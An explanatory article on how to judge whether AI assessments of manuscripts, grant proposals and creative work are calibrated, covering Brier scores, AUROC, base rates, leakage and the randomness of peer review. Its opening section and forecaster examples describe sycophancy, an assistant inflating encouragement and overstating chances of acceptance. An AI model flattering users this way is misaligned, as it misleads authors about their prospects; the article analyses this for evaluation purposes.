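# How well AI systems predict whether a user's creative or professional work will succeed

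## What does it mean for an AI's verdict on someone's work to be calibrated?

People who write papers, grant proposals, business plans and stories often ask an AI system whether their work is good enough before they send it to a gatekeeper, meaning a person or panel who accepts or rejects submissions, such as a reviewer, editor, funder or literary agent. Most use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The work's outcome is whether somebody eventually accepts, funds, buys or cites it. Anyone who kept the AI's reply can then check it against the outcome, so how far to trust such replies is an empirical question. Meteorologists developed many of the tools for this kind of checking decades ago to evaluate rain forecasts.

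An AI can rank work in the right order even when the chances of success it states or implies are far too high or too low. Readers easily mistake evidence of good ranking for evidence that the chances are accurate, so the two need to be assessed separately throughout.

Suppose a user uploads a manuscript and asks an assistant whether it is publishable, and the assistant calls it "ready to submit". The phrase mixes a judgment of quality (the argument holds and the writing is clear), a forecast of a decision (an editor will probably not reject it outright), and encouragement. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can increase the encouragement. The user cannot tell from the wording how much each of the three contributed. Calibration concerns the forecast, since that is the part a later decision can confirm or contradict, but the other two affect how confident the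 forecast sounds.

### Where the score comes from

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) is, given the text so far. Developers fit it to an enormous quantity of writing, then train it further so that its output reads as helpful replies. It writes a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text, and repeating. When a user asks it to score a manuscript, it produces the score the same way, by picking a token such as "8" to follow the manuscript and the request. Here, "AI score" means any such number, or a verdict in words such as "ready to submit". The model can produce a score without working out how many comparable manuscripts a journal accepts, although a model that reasons in writing before it answers, or that searches the web, may work that out.

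A single score also hides how a model's probability is spread across the other scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that a model acting as a judge has a probability for every score on the scale, but usually only the most likely score is reported. Suppose a model puts 90% on an 8 and 10% on a 7 for one manuscript, and 40% on an 8, 35% on a 7 and 25% on a 6 for another. Both writers see an 8, although the probability-weighted averages are 7.9 and 7.15. *TrustJudge* proposes reporting the average instead, which would preserve this difference.

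Part of the score an AI gives a manuscript comes from the model's bias toward certain numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five small open models to produce random integers and found that each produced some numbers more often than others. They then subtracted this bias when the same models scored texts. On news summaries, the average squared gap between the models' scores and human scores fell from 2.15 to 1.02, while the average rank correlation with the human scores rose only from 0.34 to 0.38. So the bias had distorted the level of the scores more than their order. The correction made little difference when the models judged how helpful chatbot replies were. These models are also far smaller than the commercial assistants most people use, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

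### What would make "publishable" true

Almost any competent paper can be published somewhere eventually, so the claim that a paper is "publishable" can be judged true or false only if it specifies a venue and a deadline. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (Lu, Luo and Yu, 2026) counts a paper presented at a finance conference in 2024 as a success if it was online at one of the top three finance journals within two years of the conference. Papers published in other journals counted as failures, and 6.5% of the papers succeeded. A longer list of journals or a five-year window could turn some of the failures into successes, even though the manuscripts would be the same.

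That 6.5% is a base rate, the share of all comparable submissions that succeed. A forecast that names a venue and a deadline can come true without a base rate, but readers need one to tell whether "a 20% chance" is high praise or faint praise. For the finance papers, it would be high praise. At the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that accepted 27.4% of submissions, it would put a paper below average. The base rate also depends on which submissions count as comparable. Papers on the program of a major finance meeting have already passed one selection, and their authors tend to be established, so the rate for all submissions to a journal could be quite different.

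Acceptance is also not the same as quality. Lu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each finance paper separately for originality, significance, correctness and exposition. Only the correctness and exposition scores helped predict which papers the journals would publish. Yet according to a referee guide they cite, most submitted papers are correct, and the decision often depends on importance. An assistant may therefore be right that a paper is sound and well written even when rejection is the most likely result.

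Later impact, such as citations, sales or readership, is another target. Lu and colleagues point to classic papers that journals first rejected, and some accepted papers are never cited. Human decisions are also noisy, so a different panel might have decided otherwise. Any study that finds an AI "accurate" has measured it against one of these targets, and the result may not hold for the others.

### Calibration and discrimination

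A forecaster is calibrated if works succeed about as often as it predicts, so about 20% of the works it gives a 20% chance should succeed. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. One rejected manuscript doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because about three in ten works given that chance should fail.

Verdicts in words can be calibrated or miscalibrated in much the same sense. One can check by counting how many of the manuscripts an assistant called "ready to submit" to a given journal were accepted. If the journal accepted 10 out of 100, the phrase has in practice meant a 10% chance of acceptance, whatever the authors took it to mean. If the assistant says it to nearly everyone, authors learn roughly the base rate of acceptance, which they could have looked up.

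Discrimination is the ability to give higher scores to work that succeeds than to work that fails. A forecaster can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. If a journal accepts 10 of 100 manuscripts, a forecaster who gives each one a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not separate the manuscripts that will be accepted from the rest. A second forecaster gives 99% to the ten that the journal later accepts and 90% to the ninety that it rejects. This forecaster ranks every accepted manuscript above every rejected one but is badly calibrated, because it gave a 90% chance to manuscripts that were all rejected.

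Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", and their nearest term for discrimination is "resolution". Zhu and Ebert note that a statistician can in principle always correct reliability afterward, but that no such correction improves resolution. Suppose that every work an assistant scored at 90% has failed and every work it scored at 99% has succeeded. A user with a record of those scores and outcomes can read 90% as 0% and 99% as 100%. Converting raw scores into probabilities this way is called recalibration. It can't help with the forecaster who said 10% to everyone, because identical forecasts give no way to tell the manuscripts apart. In this respect, an AI that overrates everyone's work but ranks it well is much more useful than a calibrated one that cannot rank.

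### Scoring a set of forecasts

The commonest single grade for probability forecasts comes from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

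B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and his published figures for forecasts with two possible outcomes are double what the modern formula gives.

Gaming fails for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

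(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term and makes it zero by stating p = q. A score is called strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Brier also concluded that a forecaster with no skill should state the base rate every time rather than call the more common result certain.

In the earlier example, a journal accepts 10 of 100 manuscripts. An assistant that gives every manuscript a 70% chance has a squared error of 0.09 on each of the 10 successes and 0.49 on each of the 90 failures, for a Brier score of 0.45. Giving every manuscript 10% yields a score of 0.09. A more discerning forecaster gives 35% to each of 20 manuscripts, 7 of which are accepted, and 3.75% to each of the other 80, 3 of which are accepted. This forecaster scores about 0.074. The large improvement from 0.45 to 0.09 requires no insight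 into any individual manuscript, so all of the forecaster's insight is reflected in the much smaller improvement from 0.09 to 0.074.

A decomposition from Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, makes this visible by splitting the score into three parts:

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Write Pₖ for the probability stated in group k, nₖ for the number of works in the group, fₖ for the share of them that succeeded, and b for the base rate over all N works. Then

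reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures how far the stated chances are from the observed success rates, so a small value is good, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates spread from the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* proves the decomposition in a way that makes it easier to see where the terms come from. It compares the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts: the ones issued, the same ones after relabeling each group with its true success rate, and the base rate alone. Reliability is how much the relabeling lowers the score. Resolution is how much lower the relabeled forecasts score than the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate's own score.

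That last quantity also gives a natural zero point. The skill score is

skill = 1 − B / B(reference)

When the base rate is the reference, a score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the forecasts are no better than the base rate, and negative scores have no lower limit. Siegert warns that the base rate is often too weak a reference when a better simple forecast is available. For manuscripts, the obvious one is based on the author's track record. If an AI can't predict success better than the author's publication list does, it has gained little by reading the manuscript.

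The discrimination half of the question has its own measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it to radiologists in terms that need no curve. Pair every success with every failure. Award 1 point if the success has the higher score, half a point for a tie, and nothing otherwise, then average:

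AUROC = total points / (number of successes × number of failures)

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In one example, a single reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the area was 0.893.

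The 10 accepted and 90 rejected manuscripts make 900 pairs, and the discerning forecaster scores 700 points on them, for an AUROC of 0.78. A fourth forecaster picks out the same 20 manuscripts but talks like an enthusiastic assistant, giving them a 90% chance of acceptance and the other 80 a 70% chance.

| Stated chances | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Skill | AUROC |
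|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to all | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.50 |
| 10% to all | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 35% to 20, 3.75% to 80 | 0.074 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 90% to the same 20, 70% to 80 | 0.486 | 0.412 | 0.016 | −4.4 | 0.78 |

The enthusiastic forecaster has the worst Brier score in the table but ties for the best AUROC. If a study reported only one of these measures, the forecaster could look like a failure or a success, depending on which one.

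Many outcomes are not a yes or a no. For reviewers' ratings or citation counts, researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces every value by its rank and then correlates the ranks. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a work's two ranks. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order).

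### What each measure misses

AUROC and rank correlation depend only on the order of the scores. Adding three points to every score on a ten-point scale changes neither, provided no score would exceed the maximum. They therefore cannot detect score inflation, where an AI's scores are higher on average than human judges' scores for the same work. When successes are rare, a respectable AUROC is also a poor guide to any one author's prospects. The forecaster in the example had an AUROC of 0.78, but the journal rejected 13 of the 20 manuscripts the forecaster favored.

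Judging forecasters by calibration alone can make a useful one look bad. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal conclave with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest is less well calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners succeeded, not 10%. Yet the second forecast is clearly more useful. It also has the better Brier score, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better), but the difference is easy to overlook.

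Measured calibration is also unreliable in small samples. If 20 manuscripts each have a true 35% chance of acceptance, a journal might easily accept anywhere from 3 to 11 of them, so accepting exactly 7, as in the example, would be partly luck. Putting each manuscript in its own group makes the problem worse, because every group's success rate is then 0 or 1. Siegert mentions smoother recalibration methods, such as logistic regression, that avoid this overfitting.

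Brier scores can't be compared directly across samples with different base rates. A forecaster who always predicts the base rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.25 where half of all submissions succeed, 0.20 at ICLR's rate and 0.06 for the finance papers. A score of 0.09 would be excellent in a sample where half succeed, but would show no skill at a journal that accepts one in ten. Averaging scores over questions with different base rates causes a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the 50% questions scores about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but is moderately good on the 50% questions gets a better score, about 0.1. That ranking is backwards for anyone interested in selective venues, where success is the rare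 event.

Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, is the least useful of these measures for this purpose. The forecaster who gave all 100 manuscripts a 10% chance and the one who picked out the promising 20 are both right 90 times, because neither ever went above 50%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, and using accuracy as a sanity check at most. The logarithmic score averages the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong far more harshly than the Brier score, which squares the error.

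### Why a score of 70 is not a 70 percent chance

Many assistants grade work from 0 to 100, but these grades can be far from the work's percentage chance of success. GPT-4o gave the finance papers an average of 81.9, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, while 6.5% of them reached a top-three journal in the time allowed. Differences of two or three points were still informative, since a paper scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to succeed, an increase of 2.9 percentage points. Researchers use the term "range compression" when strong and weak work get scores in the same narrow band.

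*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) gives enough detail to work out what particular scores meant. Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, the commercial manuscript-review system that the study tests, though he publicly committed to his hypotheses before matching any scores to decisions. AIPR graded 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 from 0 to 100, and Georgantas chose the sample so that half were rejected papers. Of the papers that scored 70 or 71, 65% had been accepted, but the closeness of the score to the acceptance rate is an accident of the sample. Only 23% of papers scoring 64 to 66 had been accepted, and the conference as a whole accepted 27.4% of its submissions, not half.

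Moving a probability from a study's sample to a real venue takes one formula. Write the probability as odds, p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule makes these odds the product of the base-rate odds and a factor for how much more often successes get that score than failures do. Only the base-rate odds change with the venue, so

new odds = old odds × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

where b is the base rate in the study and b′ the base rate at the venue. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by 1 plus themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general version for any number of categories. Their motivating case is medical: researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then use it on a population in which few are sick.

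For the ICLR papers, the study's base rate of acceptance is 50%, or odds of 1, and the conference's is 27.4%, or odds of about 0.38. An acceptance rate of 65% is odds of 1.86. Multiplying those odds by 0.38 to adjust for the conference's base rate gives 0.70, a probability of 41%.

| AIPR score | Accepted in the half-and-half sample | Converted to ICLR's base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 10% | 4% |
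| 64–66 | 23% | 10% |
| 67–69 | 55% | 32% |
| 70–71 | 65% | 41% |
| 72–81 | 82% | 63% |

A paper that scores 75 is about six times as likely to be accepted as one that scores 65. Reading the scores as percentages would hide this difference, as would any round-number threshold. Georgantas had set a cutoff of 60 in advance as a diagnostic. That cutoff predicted acceptance for almost all of the 100 papers he graded with AIPR's production model. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones) was 51%, about the same as guessing. But the same scores ranked the papers with an AUROC of 0.87.

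The formula assumes, as Saerens and colleagues state openly, that accepted work in the new setting looks like accepted work in the old one, and likewise for rejected work, so that only the proportions differ. The ICLR sample doesn't fully meet this assumption. Georgantas oversampled orals, the conference's top tier, and they make up a third of the sample's accepted papers, so the 63% is probably somewhat too high. Using the table for a finance journal by plugging in 6.5% would break the assumption outright, because nothing guarantees that a finance paper with a 70 resembles a machine learning paper with a 70. Where the assumption does hold, changing the base rate doesn't affect AUROC, so it is a sensible number to take from a study with an artificially balanced sample. Calibration and Brier scores are poor choices because they do change with the base rate.

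### Leakage

All of these measures assume that the AI made a forecast. If the model already had information about the outcome, from its training data or a search, its score partly reflects that information rather than its ability to predict, a problem called leakage. The risk is greatest for famous work. A model asked to assess the opening chapters of a well-known novel has very likely been trained on reviews, sales figures and reading lists that mention it. A user's new manuscript has no outcome yet, so a study with leakage overstates how accurately the model can predict its success.

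The trace can be indirect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe later events as a common cause: what happened in the world decides the outcome and also shapes the text that people go on to write, and a model trained on that text picks up information about the outcome even if the test question appears nowhere in it. They model the effect as a pull. If the honest forecast would have been p and the leaked information has weight w, the model states

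(1 − w) × p + w × y

When a forecast gives weight w to a remembered outcome, its error is (1 − w) times the honest error, so the Brier score shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². At w = 0.5, the squared error falls by 75%, compared with 100% for full memorization. At w = 0.3, it falls by 51%. Suppose a journal accepted a manuscript whose honest chance was 10%. Giving half the weight to memory raises the forecast to 55% and cuts the squared error from 0.81 to 0.20, and a 55% forecast doesn't look suspicious.

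The main guard is the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. A model that is frozen at that date and cannot search has no access to later decisions. Georgantas relied on this. He used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI says has a cutoff at the end of August 2025, and ICLR released its decisions in January 2026. Lu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 on papers presented from January 2024. They also asked the model whether each paper had been published. For 90% of the papers, it answered that it did not know, even when given the authors' names. The scores predicted publication just as well after the analysis accounted for these answers.

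Stated knowledge cutoffs are less exact than they look, because companies publish them to tell users where a model becomes unreliable, not to help anyone design experiments. GPT-4o's documentation gave its cutoff as October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a mid-November summit that it otherwise said it knew nothing about. They could not rule out a good guess, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. They advise leaving a margin of a few months or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit as long as nobody adds later facts to its system prompt. According to research surveyed in *OracleProto* (2026), effective cutoffs can also vary by topic, and telling a model to ignore what it knows, or to pretend that the date is earlier, does not reliably work. Search engines limited to older pages also leak later information,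 because pages change without their dates changing and current algorithms rank old pages by what later turned out to matter.

Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's performance before and after its training cutoff cannot show on its own whether answers leaked into the training data. They gave five leading models only questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by enough for the usual check to flag them for leakage. A model legitimately has more information about the period close to its cutoff, and that advantage shrinks on later questions, as an advantage from leakage would. Telling the two apart requires further evidence, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff (the legitimate advantage should fade gradually) or a comparison with a model whose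 training ended before any of the outcomes.

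## How predictable are the decisions of reviewers, editors and funders?

Even without leakage, neither an AI nor a person could predict every decision correctly from the work alone, because each decision depends partly on who reviews it. One panel may accept a paper that an equally qualified panel would reject, and reading the paper more closely does not reveal which panel it will get. The best measurements of this effect come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that has twice had two committees review the same papers.

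### The NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the NeurIPS program chairs chose about 10% of the conference's 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had each group review those papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. That fraction is imprecise because so few papers were accepted. The chairs estimated that a second committee would also accept between about 38% and 64% of the accepted papers.

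Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for a random 10% of papers, plus two area chairs (senior reviewers who recommend a decision), and divided them at random between two copies of each paper. Nobody told the committees that the copies existed. Of the 882 papers still in the running when the first reviews came out, authors withdrew 118 after reading them. The committees decided the rest as follows:

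| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. Committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. A paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had not (18% excluding withdrawn papers).

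Afterward, the chairs showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the area chairs called the paper borderline, and in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision. In only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. In some of the more serious disagreements, one committee had found an incorrect proof, or very similar earlier work, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

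The experiment could have exaggerated the disagreement, because some authors put their effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores. The effect was probably small, since only two of the 50 papers whose authors commented on just the higher-scoring copy were accepted.

Decisions do not seem to have become much more or less predictable since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR from 2017 to 2025, and estimated that new reviewers would change 20–25% of decisions, with no clear trend. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 22% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn, but the real committees disagreed on 27%.

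### How good could a forecast be?

Suppose a forecaster knows only how one committee voted and has to predict the other's decision. The forecaster should give a 49% chance to papers that the first committee accepted and 15% to the rest. For a yes-or-no signal like this, AUROC depends on two shares: how many of the eventual successes got a yes, and how many of the eventual failures did. Using the 2021 figures,

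AUROC = (1 + 0.494 − 0.149) / 2 = 0.67

Predicting the base rate of 22.7% for every paper would give a Brier score of 0.176, and knowing the first committee's vote lowers it only to 0.155. So one group of experts' decision after reading and discussing a paper is a fairly weak predictor of another group's decision.

An ideal forecaster could do better, because the first committee's vote is itself partly luck. Imagine that a very large number of committees reviewed the same paper, and let p be the share that would accept it. Nobody can make a better forecast from the paper alone than p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). Two committees disagree about that paper with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice as much. The best possible Brier score is therefore half the rate of disagreement:

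lowest possible Brier score = 0.230 / 2 = 0.115

That is a skill score of 0.35 relative to the base rate, where 1 would be perfect. The calculation requires no assumption about how p varies between papers, but it does assume that the forecaster knows nothing about which reviewers the paper will get.

Some of the gap between 0.155 and 0.115 comes from information that a yes-or-no decision discards. A paper a committee loved and one it barely accepted both count as a yes. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. If scores followed a bell curve and each committee accepted the 23% of papers it scored highest, one committee's scores would predict the other's decisions with an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.67 for its yes-or-no decisions.

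The ceiling for AUROC depends on how p varies. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) fitted a curve to the NeurIPS results and estimated that the best possible forecaster would get 83% of decisions right, compared with 74% for rejecting every paper. They call this estimate a soft reference point. Their curve implies a maximum AUROC of about 0.89, but they combined a disagreement rate that includes withdrawn papers with a higher acceptance rate. Fitting the same kind of curve to the 882 papers alone gives about 0.87. Georgantas reported the same AUROC for AIPR, though on a sample with more of the conference's top papers than a normal sample.

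Most of the luck in whether a paper is accepted comes from the scores that reviewers give. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) reports that a simple cutoff on those scores predicts about 91% of ICLR decisions, but an author asking an AI for advice before submitting does not have them yet.

### Why a 90% forecast is rarely justified

If reviewers measured quality perfectly, every paper above a threshold would get in and every paper below it would not. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) uses a simple model to work out what happens when they make errors. The sharp step becomes a slope:

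P(accept) ≈ Φ((q − t) / σ)

Here q is the paper's quality, t is the threshold, σ is the size of the reviewers' errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the threshold into a probability. A paper at the threshold has a 50% chance of acceptance. To have a 90% chance, it must be 1.28σ above the threshold. Few papers are that far above it when the errors are large.

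Curves fitted to the NeurIPS data suggest that only about 1–3% of submissions have more than a 90% chance of acceptance, while more than 40% have less than a 10% chance. These shares are rough because they depend on the shape of the curve, but the 2021 committees' strongest recommendations also suggest that few papers are almost certain to be accepted. The committees recommended 48 papers as spotlights, an honor above ordinary acceptance, and the other committee rejected 26 of them. All six papers recommended for oral presentations, which are rarer still, were accepted.

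An assistant can often reasonably be confident that a work will be rejected, but almost never that it will be accepted. Authors are no better at predicting acceptance than an enthusiastic assistant. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked authors submitting to NeurIPS in 2021 to estimate their papers' chances of acceptance. The median estimate was about 70%, but the conference accepted about 26% of submissions that year.

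### Which base rate to start from

A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR reports that it accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, or the 27.4% used earlier. Authors withdrew 5,042 of those papers and the organizers rejected 779 for breaking rules, so the rate among papers that reached a decision was 39%. For someone who has not submitted yet, 27.4% is the better starting estimate, because the 39% leaves out authors who withdrew after bad reviews. Researchers who test an AI only on papers that reached a decision also leave out many of the easy rejections.

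That year's decisions were also unusual because someone exploited a security flaw to publish the identities of many authors and reviewers. The organizers responded by resetting all scores to what they had been before authors replied and assigning new area chairs. They found that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. But the new area chairs had to guess where interrupted discussions would have ended, which could have made individual decisions harder to predict.

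### Journals and funders

Studies of journals usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 2021 NeurIPS committees, kappa was 0.35, the same as the maximum skill score above. The two match because, when two interchangeable judges each say yes or no, kappa equals the best skill score that anyone could achieve from the work alone.

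Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17 for agreement between individual reviewers. A journal that combines several reviews would be more consistent than any one reviewer. But studies with more manuscripts tended to find less agreement, so the small studies may overstate reviewers' consistency.

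*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for alternatives to kappa and concludes that reviewers at the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* agreed substantially about which papers to accept. Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree most of the time. Two reviewers who each reject 95% of manuscripts at random will agree on about 90% of them and have a kappa of 0. But an author who already knows the base rate learns nothing from either reviewer's decision, so kappa is the more relevant measure for forecasting.

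In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and showed no agreement about their quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

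However, the NIH had eventually funded every one of those proposals, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) show in *When zero may not be zero* that if a sample contains only the top fifth of proposals or less, researchers can easily estimate zero agreement even when reviewers do agree across the full range. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank strong proposals, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell strong proposals from weak ones.

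Data on a wider range of applications are more encouraging. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, was between 0.50 and 0.65. Earlier studies they cite found 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, so correcting for them would gain a funder very little.

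### Why weak work is easier to judge

The NeurIPS figures imply that a second committee would uphold 85% of the first one's rejections but only 49% of its acceptances, mostly because rejection is more common. Committees deciding at random would uphold 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. In both cases, the real committees closed about 35% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The figures therefore give little support to the claim, common among researchers, that reviewers are better at recognizing bad work than good work.

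The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best ones. Their scores differed more for the poorer applications, but this didn't affect their agreement on funding because none of those scores was near the cutoff.

Scores and citations give better evidence of a real asymmetry between accepted and rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years after the 2014 conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but clearly above zero. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) found a similar pattern in reviewers' agreement with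 each other at a 2025 language-processing conference, with correlations of 0.41 for rejected papers and 0.21 for accepted ones. But only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review, so this adds little evidence.

One likely explanation is that a serious flaw lowers every reviewer's score, while the choice among sound papers depends on how much each reviewer cares about the result. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores comes from opinions that other reviewers don't share. Accepted papers also have similar scores, so chance has more influence on their order. The German journal is an exception, since its reviewers agreed about acceptance but not about rejection.

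Gatekeepers reject some very good work. *How Are the Mighty Fallen* (Gans and Shepherd, 1994) collects rejection stories from leading economists. Journals rejected George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" three times before one published it, and the paper later helped earn him a Nobel Prize. We can't tell from such stories how often reviewers make mistakes, because nobody collects the papers that deserved rejection. The papers submitted to the 2014 conference are a fairer sample, and the most cited rejected paper among them has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

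### When the public decides

Luck also affects how well books, songs and films do after a gatekeeper accepts them, because people pay attention to what other people like. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 visitors to a website listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned the others at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

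All eight worlds started with the same songs and no downloads, so any differences in the final rankings came from chance and from people influencing each other. Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with download counts than among people choosing independently, and which songs became hits varied from world to world. Both effects grew when the researchers also sorted the songs by popularity, which made the counts more noticeable. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings.

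This is a bigger problem for a forecaster than disagreement between reviewers. A journal could reduce the luck in its decisions by asking more reviewers, but adding listeners to a world does not average out the luck in the same way, because each new listener reacts to earlier listeners' choices. An AI could therefore judge a song's appeal perfectly and still fail to predict whether it will be a hit.

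### Are noisy decisions a fair test of an AI?

An author who asks how likely a conference is to accept a paper is asking about the conference's actual decision, including the luck involved. Randomness in that decision limits how accurate a forecast can be, but it does not excuse overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster should give less extreme probabilities when the outcome is more random.

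Researchers disagree more about whether the same decisions can test an AI's judgment of quality. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) gives the practical case for using them, which is that nobody can observe scientific truth at the time of review and reviewers' scores represent the current standards of their field. It calls this view credible but rejects matching those scores as the main goal for an AI, and proposes that AI systems produce evidence people can check instead. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that no ground truth for paper quality exists, so nobody can establish that an AI is less biased than human reviewers.

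Georgantas takes a middle position, arguing that anyone who claims a score tracks quality has to allow for the unreliability of the human verdicts. There is a standard correction for random errors. If an AI's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with one committee's scores, and two committees' scores have a correlation of 0.59 with each other, dividing 0.50 by the square root of 0.59 gives an estimated correlation of 0.65 between the AI's scores and the average verdict of a great many committees.

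The correction does not remove errors that all the committees share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. They also see some value in inconsistency, because if one committee undervalues a type of paper, the next may judge it fairly. If every committee used the same AI model, such papers could lose that second chance.

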